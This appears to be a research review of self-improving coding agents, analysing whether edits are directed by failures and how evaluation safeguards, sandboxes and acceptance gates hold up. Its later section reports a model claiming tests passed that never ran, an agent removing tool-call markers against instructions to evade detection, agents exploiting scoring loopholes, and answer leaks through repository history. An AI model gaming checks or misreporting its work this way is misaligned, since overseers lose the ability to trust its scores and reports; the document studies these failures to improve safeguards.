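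For a single edit, the measure is called directedness:

$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(F \setminus \{e\})$$

Here $e$ is the target and $F$ is the set of tasks the parent failed. $Y(e)$ is 1 if the child solves the target and 0 if not, and $\bar{Y}(F \setminus \{e\})$ is the share of the parent's other failures that the child solves. Both terms are measured on the same child, so an agent that is better at everything gets no advantage.

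The logs cover six runs: the DGM, the version in which the first agent makes every edit, and the version without an archive, each on SWE-bench and Polyglot. In 145 edits, the child worked and the evaluator had tested it on the target. These children repaired 12 targets (8.3%), compared with 16.4 expected by chance. They repaired 11.6% of their parents' other failures, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates is −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Rong He also found no sign that edits helped more with other tasks in the target's programming language or repository.

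The DGM's design makes this result less surprising. The fixed diagnosis step instructs o1 to propose a general improvement, and the agent that writes the code is never given the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three failures from two repositories all led to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines. Such a tool may help equally with every task, and its directedness would then be zero, however useful it is. The result therefore counts against the claim that the DGM improves by fixing the failures it examines, but it doesn't show that the edits were bad or the diagnoses wrong.

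### Average edits and simulated runs

Rong He also compared each child with its parent on the SWE-bench tasks both had attempted, because directedness doesn't measure whether an edit raises the overall score. Out of 58 tasks, a child produced by a typical DGM edit solved about 7 that its parent had failed and failed about 6 that its parent had solved.

He then simulated each run 2,000 times with edits whose true effects averaged zero. The simulations used the DGM's rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and used estimates from the real runs for the spread of effects, the share of working children and the noise level.

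| SWE-bench run | Average change per edit (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Best score in the real run | Median best score in simulations (5th–95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | +1.1 | 7.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 (0.37–0.65) |
| First agent makes every edit | −0.7 | 6.9 | 0.39 | 0.44 (0.31–0.59) |
| No archive | +0.1 | 3.3 | 0.23 | 0.24 (0.23–0.27) |

Selection among edits with no average benefit is therefore enough to produce a curve like the DGM's. Rong He rightly calls this a sufficiency check, because the simulations' settings come from the runs they reproduce. The match for the run without an archive means little, because edits in that simulation had no effect by assumption.

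The averages are too uncertain to show that the DGM's edits had no benefit. With 39 edits and a standard deviation of 7.2, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the true average behind the measured +1.1 could plausibly be zero or a useful gain. If the true average were +1.1, a lineage of ten edits would gain 11 points, the same as the DGM's lead over the version with a fixed editor. The measured averages may also be slightly too low. The DGM tends to select parents with high scores, and some of those scores are high by luck, so the children will tend to score lower than their parents even if the edits do nothing.

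Edits can average zero effect and still include real improvements for selection to find. After allowing for noise, Rong He estimates that the true effects of DGM edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, which that run had never used. It scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0%. Chance fluctuations in the original scores can't explain gains this large on new tasks and with a new model. The best agent from the Polyglot run carried over less well to the new model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored only 1.2 points higher than the first agent on Polyglot.

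### What self-editing did change

Self-editing had a clearer effect on viability, the share of attempts that yield a working agent. Rong He found that viability on SWE-bench was 49% when agents edited themselves and 33% when the first agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%.

The gap in viability on SWE-bench grew during the run. With self-editing, viability rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second, while with the fixed editor it fell from 42% to 23%. Across both benchmarks, when the first agent did the editing, a parent that scored 10 points higher had about 60% lower odds of producing a working child, but the odds did not fall with self-editing. A plausible reason is that the first agent could only overwrite whole files, which becomes riskier as the code grows, while later agents had tools for editing selected text.

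This supports part of the DGM's central assumption, since agents did become more reliable at editing their own code. But Rong He saw no larger gains from better parents, and the average gain per edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations, perhaps because early versions had more faults that were easy to fix.

Higher viability gives selection more working children to choose from, so it can raise the best score even if the average edit is no better. In the simulations, the DGM's median best score was 7 points higher than the fixed editor's. Both simulations used zero-mean edits with nearly the same spread, so viability probably accounts for most of that difference. Viability could therefore explain much of the 11-point lead in the real runs, and the simulated ranges overlap so widely that luck could explain the rest. The benefit is limited, however, because raising viability from 43% to 100%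 would increase the number of working children by a factor of 2.3.

The DGM paper's own count shows a similar gap (51.3% against 32.5%), but the version without an archive did no better than the fixed editor, even though its agents also edited themselves. This is probably because a poor editor in that version remains the only parent until it produces a working child, whereas an archive lets the loop switch to another agent. High viability may therefore require both self-editing and a choice of editors.

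*SelfSearch* (2026) averages the success of the final agents from all the lineages in a search, so its comparison depends less on one lucky winner. Keeping the first agent as the editor lowered average success on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. Removing access to records of earlier rounds lowered it by similar amounts, 2.1 and 2.9 points. With the GPT model, the fixed editor did slightly better in one lineage, so the benefit of self-editing was neither large nor consistent.

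### When relevant feedback helps

Rong He ran controlled experiments to test what happens when the editor sees the failure directly, which the DGM logs can't show. In these experiments, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its own instructions after seeing a failed question, its response and the correct answer.

The first experiment used 180 reasoning questions and two sets of instructions. One set was short and had no deliberate errors, while the other included three bad rules, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

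| Starting instructions | Targets repaired | Other failures repaired | Average score change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 51.9% | 27.4% | −19.0 |
| Planted errors | 60.7% | 24.4% | +5.4 |

The edits were clearly directed in both cases, but they raised the score only when the instructions contained planted errors. The net change depends on repairs and damage together:

$$\text{score change} = \frac{\text{failures repaired} - \text{correct answers broken}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

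When the starting instructions had no planted errors, an average edit repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers, a net change of $(10 - 44)/180$, or −19 points. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their form, for example because the model ran out of space before answering. Many edits had rewritten the line that limited reasoning length and specified the answer format. More lenient scoring and a longer output limit recovered about half the loss.

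Even an obvious fault could be hard to diagnose. One planted rule required the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the scoring code accepted only "5". In 6 of 12 cases, the diagnosis wrongly attributed the error to the model not following the rule. None of the 12 edits corrected the problem.

A second experiment, with an analysis plan written in advance, kept the target failure the same and changed which failure the editor saw. Qwen3-4B's repair rate was 20 points higher when it saw the target failure than when it saw another from the same category (confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8 points). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. In a third setting, where an agent wrote short programs to answer questions about a shop, seeing a similar failure helped as much as seeing the target because the same bugs caused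 both. Seeing an unrelated failure helped much less.

This experiment also kept the answer format outside the editable text. Qwen3-4B's edits broke 5–7% of correct answers on unseen questions, compared with 31% in the first experiment, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Eight rounds of editing and selection still changed the score of instructions without planted errors by less than a point on unseen questions, but added 13 to 15 points when the instructions contained a planted rule to remove. The prompt-rewriting method GEPA gave similar results in both cases.

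Feedback can therefore direct an edit, but the edit raises the score only if it fixes more than it breaks. This is easier when many failures share a cause. Rong He doesn't claim that this holds for self-improving agents in general. The controlled experiments used models with about 4 billion parameters and mostly artificial faults. The DGM logs come from a single system that used o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each agent once and tested most of the Polyglot child agents on only 10 tasks. Current models might diagnose failures much better than these did.

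### Comparing agents to improve the diagnosis

The Mendel Gödel Machine tries to diagnose failures better by comparing attempts across tasks or lineages. A single failure may have many causes, such as searching the wrong files, misreading a test or running out of time. If another agent solved the same task with the same search method, that method probably didn't cause the failure. The failing agent then writes its own version of whatever made the difference, without copying the other agent's code.

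In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu and colleagues model an agent as a list of components, some of them faulty. An edit succeeds with probability

$$p = s \times \Pr(\text{the chosen component is faulty}),$$

where $s$ is the chance of repairing a faulty component once the editor has chosen it. Comparison raises $p$ by removing sound components from the list of suspects. Liu and colleagues prove that both kinds of comparison beat a single failure, provided that the evidence is sound. That condition is demanding, because two failures may have unrelated causes, and an editor that looks only for a shared one will then be misled. In their simulations, the system did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine when comparison gave no diagnostic advantage. The simulations therefore show what better diagnosis would achieve, not that comparing attempts provides it.

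The Mendel Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine each made 24 edits in the real experiments, so the number of edits can't explain the Mendel Gödel Machine's 15-point lead on Polyglot. Its lead was smaller on SWE-bench, where it solved 78.3% of 60 tasks and the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. The agents evolved on Polyglot were also tested on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that neither search had used. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent scored 26.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 13.3%, compared with an initial score of 16.7%.

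Better diagnosis is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't fit well with the results of removing one kind of comparison. According to the theory, either kind alone should beat edits based on single failures. But on Polyglot, the system without comparisons between tasks scored 79.7%, only slightly above the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and the system without comparisons between lineages scored slightly below it. The two kinds may work only in combination, or the full system may have had a lucky run. The Mendel Gödel Machine also tests agents more often on tasks that others have failed, which changes the scores that guide selection. A more direct test would measure directedness for each kind of edit, since better diagnosis should raise the share of targets repaired relative to the share of the parent's other failures repaired.

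### What the hyperagent results leave open

In the DGM-H's component test, the first meta agent and the transferred ones worked under the same conditions, so selection alone can't explain why only the transferred ones reliably produced good graders. But selection can magnify a small difference between meta agents, so the large gap in final scores doesn't show that the transferred agents' edits were better in general.

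Higher viability could account for part of the gap if the transferred meta agents broke fewer graders. It is unlikely to account for all of it unless the first meta agent hardly ever produced a working child. Format repair is a stronger candidate, because one successful edit turns a score of zero into a substantial one. If each edit has a 1% chance of repairing the format, the chance of at least one repair in 50 independent attempts is

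$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

At 10% per edit, the chance is 99.5%. A modest improvement in one skill could therefore change the typical result from failure to success, and selection would then preserve the repair.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues released the prompts, tool calls, code changes and evaluation results from their runs. Anyone can use these logs to compare the explanations:

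| Explanation | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| Higher viability | More working children from the transferred meta agents, with similar average score changes |
| Format repair | A large jump when answers become valid, then average changes near zero |
| Better edits in general | Positive average changes even after the format works, larger than the first meta agent's |

The averages should include every working child, whether or not it later became a parent. They should use only tasks that both parent and child attempted, because the DGM-H counts skipped tasks as failures. A parent's score should also come from different tasks than those used to select it, because a parent selected for a lucky score would make its children look worse by comparison.

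The maths logs may not be enough to test the last explanation, since the first meta agent rarely produced a grader that returned valid answers. The robotics logs offer a better comparison because the version with a fixed meta agent produced working reward functions. Many of that version's children probably failed the small paper-review sample and so did not receive the full evaluation, but the first three robotics attempts should still be available.

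The logs can't properly test directedness, because a hyperagent chooses which past results to read and may prefer failures that are easy to fix. In a new run, the experimenter could hide a random half of each parent's failures from the meta agent. If the feedback guides the meta agent's edits to particular failures, the parent's children should repair more of the visible failures than the hidden ones. But as in the DGM, a general improvement would help with both halves equally, so the experimenter should also report the average score change.

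## Keeping the scores honest and the edits contained

Every comparison so far depends on the assumption that a higher score means better work. That assumption can fail because a self-improvement loop keeps whatever scores well, including edits that raise the score by exploiting a weakness in the evaluator. Researchers call this gaming. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

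### An agent that removed the evidence

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues describe a side experiment on made-up tool calls. When a conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool request and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed although it had run none. The researchers tasked the DGM with fixing this.

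To make invented tool calls detectable, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool actually ran. The evaluator then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It earned up to one point per task for avoiding invented calls and, if it avoided them completely, up to one more for using tools in every model call.

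In a run of 150 iterations, the best agent that did not game the check averaged 1.67 points out of 2. Another agent scored 2.0 after two modifications without fixing the fault. Its last edit replaced the markers with a different log format, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the evaluator could no longer detect invented results.

The paper includes this edit but doesn't explain how the team first noticed the problem. A reviewer could easily mistake the edit for harmless tidying, since a comment in the code describes the new format as "structured". The edit may not have been a deliberate attempt to defeat the check, but the loop selects on score alone, so intent doesn't affect whether an edit is kept.

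The agent could not edit the evaluator, and the researchers had hidden the evaluator's checking functions from it. They found that gaming was more frequent when the agent could read those functions. But the markers used as evidence came from the agent's own code, so an edit to that code could change the evidence without changing the evaluator. It is safer to record tool calls in fixed code outside the agent. The Infinity Machine's protected kernel does this and never relies on an agent's account of what it ran.

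### Loopholes that agents found quickly

Ganesan reports four cases of gaming in the Infinity Machine, usually within a single iteration. The agents were working on research problems rather than their own improver, but a hyperagent depends on the same kind of scoring code.

One task was to design the smallest neural network that can add ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of adjustable parameters. In two and a half minutes, an agent reduced the count to one by rewriting four parameters as constants in the code, which were not counted. Stricter counting restored the true figure of five. In another task, agents searched measurements of starlight for the brief dips that a passing planet causes. The scoring code limited the credit for some kinds of claim but not for isolated dips. One agent wrote in its notebook that isolated dips could earn extra credit, and submitted 240 single dips and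 39 pairs.

In both cases, the agents had described the loophole in writing before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading agents' notes is therefore an easy way to check for loopholes, though it works only while agents write down what they are doing. Loopholes also distort the record of progress. Of the 39 runs that beat their parent's score across the first 14 problems, eight got some or all of their gain from scoring code that Ganesan later corrected.

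### The answer-key leak

Evaluation code can also leak answers by accident. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found such a leak in the released code of both Hyperagents and the DGM, affecting Polyglot-style coding tasks. The evaluation code removed the hidden tests and the reference solution from the visible files of each task's repository but left them in the repository's history, which an agent can read with ordinary commands. In some preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered them from that history.

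The Hyperagents team confirmed the leak and the proposed fix, which is to delete the history inside the agent's container. Nobody has yet shown whether the leak affected published results, but it could have affected the Polyglot scores of both the DGM and the DGM-H. Comparing scores on training and held-out tasks can't show whether it did, because the agent could reach the answers to both in the same way. The results in paper review, robotics and mathematics grading come from other kinds of tasks.

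Roesner and Kohno suggest that the older models in the published experiments, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may not have exploited the leak. The low scores support this. The DGM-H's final agents solved a median of 26.7% of the full benchmark, and an agent that routinely looked up the solutions would have solved far more. Occasional use could still matter where two versions of a system differ by only ten points. To check for it, researchers could search the task logs for commands that read the history, and they could measure its effect by rerunning the stored agents without the history.

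A leak of this kind does more damage in a self-improvement loop than in an ordinary test, because the loop can select for cheating even if no model cheats deliberately. Suppose one version adds an instruction to check a repository's history before editing, which is sensible advice for real software. Its score rises because the history contains the answers, so the loop selects it as a parent and its descendants inherit the instruction.

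Roesner and Kohno also showed that a deliberately contaminated benchmark can lead self-modifying agents to write insecure code on later, ordinary tasks. This often happened even after the agents had improved further on clean tasks. Builders should therefore check where their tasks come from as carefully as they check any other software they install.

### What the safeguards cost

**Sandboxing.** In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran all agent-written code in isolated containers with limits on memory, computation and time. The loop has to rebuild a container for every version, and the agent can't look anything up online. Limits that are too tight also discard good work. One of Ganesan's containers stopped a valid evaluation because it allowed only 2 GB of memory. A sandbox protects outside systems but does little to protect the score, since the agent stayed inside its sandbox in all the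 cases of gaming above.

The surest way to hide answers from an agent is to keep them out of its environment. Xu copied reference answers and grading tests into the environment only after the agent had finished. A script then scanned the records for suspicious behaviour, and other agents checked whatever it flagged. Any confirmed cheat would have scored zero, but the checks confirmed none. The main drawback is that tasks reserved for testing cannot guide edits, which leaves less data for improving the agent. Hidden tasks also lose some of their value each time researchers use the results to choose between designs, so someone has to keep supplying new ones.

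The DGM-H's complete logs are easy to store but take a long time to read. One run uses an estimated 83.6 million tokens, or roughly 63 million words. Much of that is the same text sent repeatedly, but even a tenth of it would take a person about 400 hours to read. Reviewing only the code changes is much faster, taking about 25 hours for 100 edits at 15 minutes each. But a reviewer can miss problems that way, since the DGM edit that removed the markers looked like routine maintenance.

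An agent can't change its own scores if the evaluator is fixed outside what it can edit, but people have to find and repair every fault in that evaluator. The scoring code for the planet search needed four rewrites, two of them to close loopholes that agents had used. A fixed evaluator can also be wrong in ways that containment won't expose. Zhang and colleagues point out that the DGM-H optimises for any bias in its benchmark. A paper grader that learns from past conference decisions may learn the reviewers' prejudices, and those prejudices will raise its score on the held-out papers.

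Xu recommends the same separation for systems in everyday use, where safeguards should stay outside the harness and people should review evolved code before running it. If a safety rule is in the harness's prompt, the agent can edit it and may delete it to get a higher score.

### A gate for accepting edits

The DGM-H archives every version that loads, while the Infinity Machine tests each proposed edit to its own prompts, tools and procedures before adopting it. Its kernel compares the candidate with the current version on two sets of tasks, one held-in and one held-out. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in score and $c$ for cost, it requires

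$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \geq -0.03, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} \geq -0.03, \qquad \frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{old}}} \leq 1.5.$$

If a candidate gains more than 0.3, the kernel holds it until a person has reviewed it.

Take an invented candidate for the paper grader, which adds a second model call for borderline papers.

| Rule | Current version | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in score falls by no more than 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.67 | Pass |
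| Held-out score falls by no more than 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Pass |
| Cost is at most 1.5 times the current cost | $4.00 | $5.60 (1.4 times) | Pass |
| A gain above 0.3 goes to a person | – | 0.05 at most | No review |

The kernel would accept this candidate even though its score on the held-out papers fell by 0.02, because a change that small could easily be noise. If the held-in score had jumped to 0.95, the kernel would have held the candidate for review, and a reviewer might have found that the grader was reading the decision from a line in the paper's header. The rule also delays legitimate repairs, such as the first fix to the grader's answer format, which could raise the score from zero to about 0.5 but would have to wait for a person to review it. Gaming that raises the score by less than 0.3 passes without review.

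The margin of 0.03 is narrow for small task sets. Suppose an edit has no effect on average but changes the result on 20 of 100 papers, each equally likely to get better or worse. The score then falls by more than 0.03 about 25% of the time. With two such sets, the gate would reject 44% of these harmless edits. Larger sets or repeated tests would reduce the errors but require more compute.

Slow decline is harder to spot because the rules do not require any gain and compare each candidate only with the version it would replace. Ten successive edits could each lose 0.02 on both sets and all pass, for a total loss of 0.20. Five successive edits that each multiplied the cost by 1.4 would make the system more than five times as expensive. Also comparing every candidate with a fixed earlier version would prevent both problems.

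The self-written playbook that the kernel rejected for its cost was the only candidate tested at the real gate. It scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks, against 0.927 for the current version, and both scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. It cost 2.02 times as much to run. Ganesan notes that the gain is within noise, and that people have to decide whether such a gain is worth twice the cost. The test itself cost $8.22 and took 57 minutes, so testing 100 candidates one after another would cost about $820 and take about four days.

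Omitting the gate is also risky. Xu's loop accepted any version that ran. In one experiment, the last edit added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible, and the score on the GAIA2 benchmark fell from 47 to 38. The loop had rerun some older tasks to help prevent such damage, but none belonged to the affected category. A gate would also have missed the fault if its tasks had left out that category.

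A strict gate would also discard the weak versions that an archive keeps as starting points for later improvements. A builder can avoid this by keeping every working version in the archive for the search and using the gate only to decide which version people use.

### Whether to widen the editable boundary

Zhang and colleagues kept evaluation and parent selection fixed in the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, but they call making both editable a promising direction and suggest eventually making the execution environment and even the hardware editable too. They warn that such systems could change far faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may become impractical as the systems grow more capable. They see the main challenge as balancing the possible benefits against how much people are willing to trust such systems, and put less emphasis on absolute guarantees.

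The earlier DGM paper is more cautious. In it, Zhang and colleagues suggest that one part of the system could stay unmodifiable and be able to evaluate and halt the rest. One practical reason they give for leaving the search process fixed is that evolving it too could require exponentially more computation to reach the same improvements.

Zhang and colleagues cite two papers that have different priorities. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth and colleagues (2025) put safety first for open-ended systems, which keep producing new things without a fixed end point. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) favour joint improvement by people and AI over AI that improves alone. Foerster also co-wrote *Hyperagents*, so these positions do not come from opposed camps.

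Letting agents edit the selection rule first is safer than starting with the evaluator. A bad selection rule wastes computation, but the scores remain valid, so people can see that progress has slowed and restore the old rule. A bad evaluator makes the scores themselves unreliable, so they may rise quickly while the agents get worse. The selection rules that hyperagents wrote, however, have not yet beaten the handwritten one. If agents may edit the evaluator, people still need a separate set of tests that the agents can neither read nor change.

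The Infinity Machine offers some early evidence on agent-written evaluators. In its autonomous mode, one agent chooses a problem and writes the scoring code before the search begins. The kernel tests that code on cases with known answers. A second agent tries to get invalid solutions past the code, and after the search a third checks the best result without seeing the code. This goes less far than letting an agent edit its evaluator during a run, because the code stays fixed once the search starts.

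These checks caught an error in the first of three runs. The first agent had taken 215 as the record for a problem about error-correcting codes, but the second found that others had already published a solution of 223. Without that correction, the system could have rediscovered a public result and announced it as a new record.

In the second run, all the checks missed a basic mistake in the scoring code. The task was to build a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 31 numbers in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The agent that wrote the code had reversed the scale. A poor network of 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The checks tested whether the code accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better networks scored higher. No agent found a network of 179, so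 the error did no harm. Ganesan had made the same mistake on an earlier task but noticed it before any search began.
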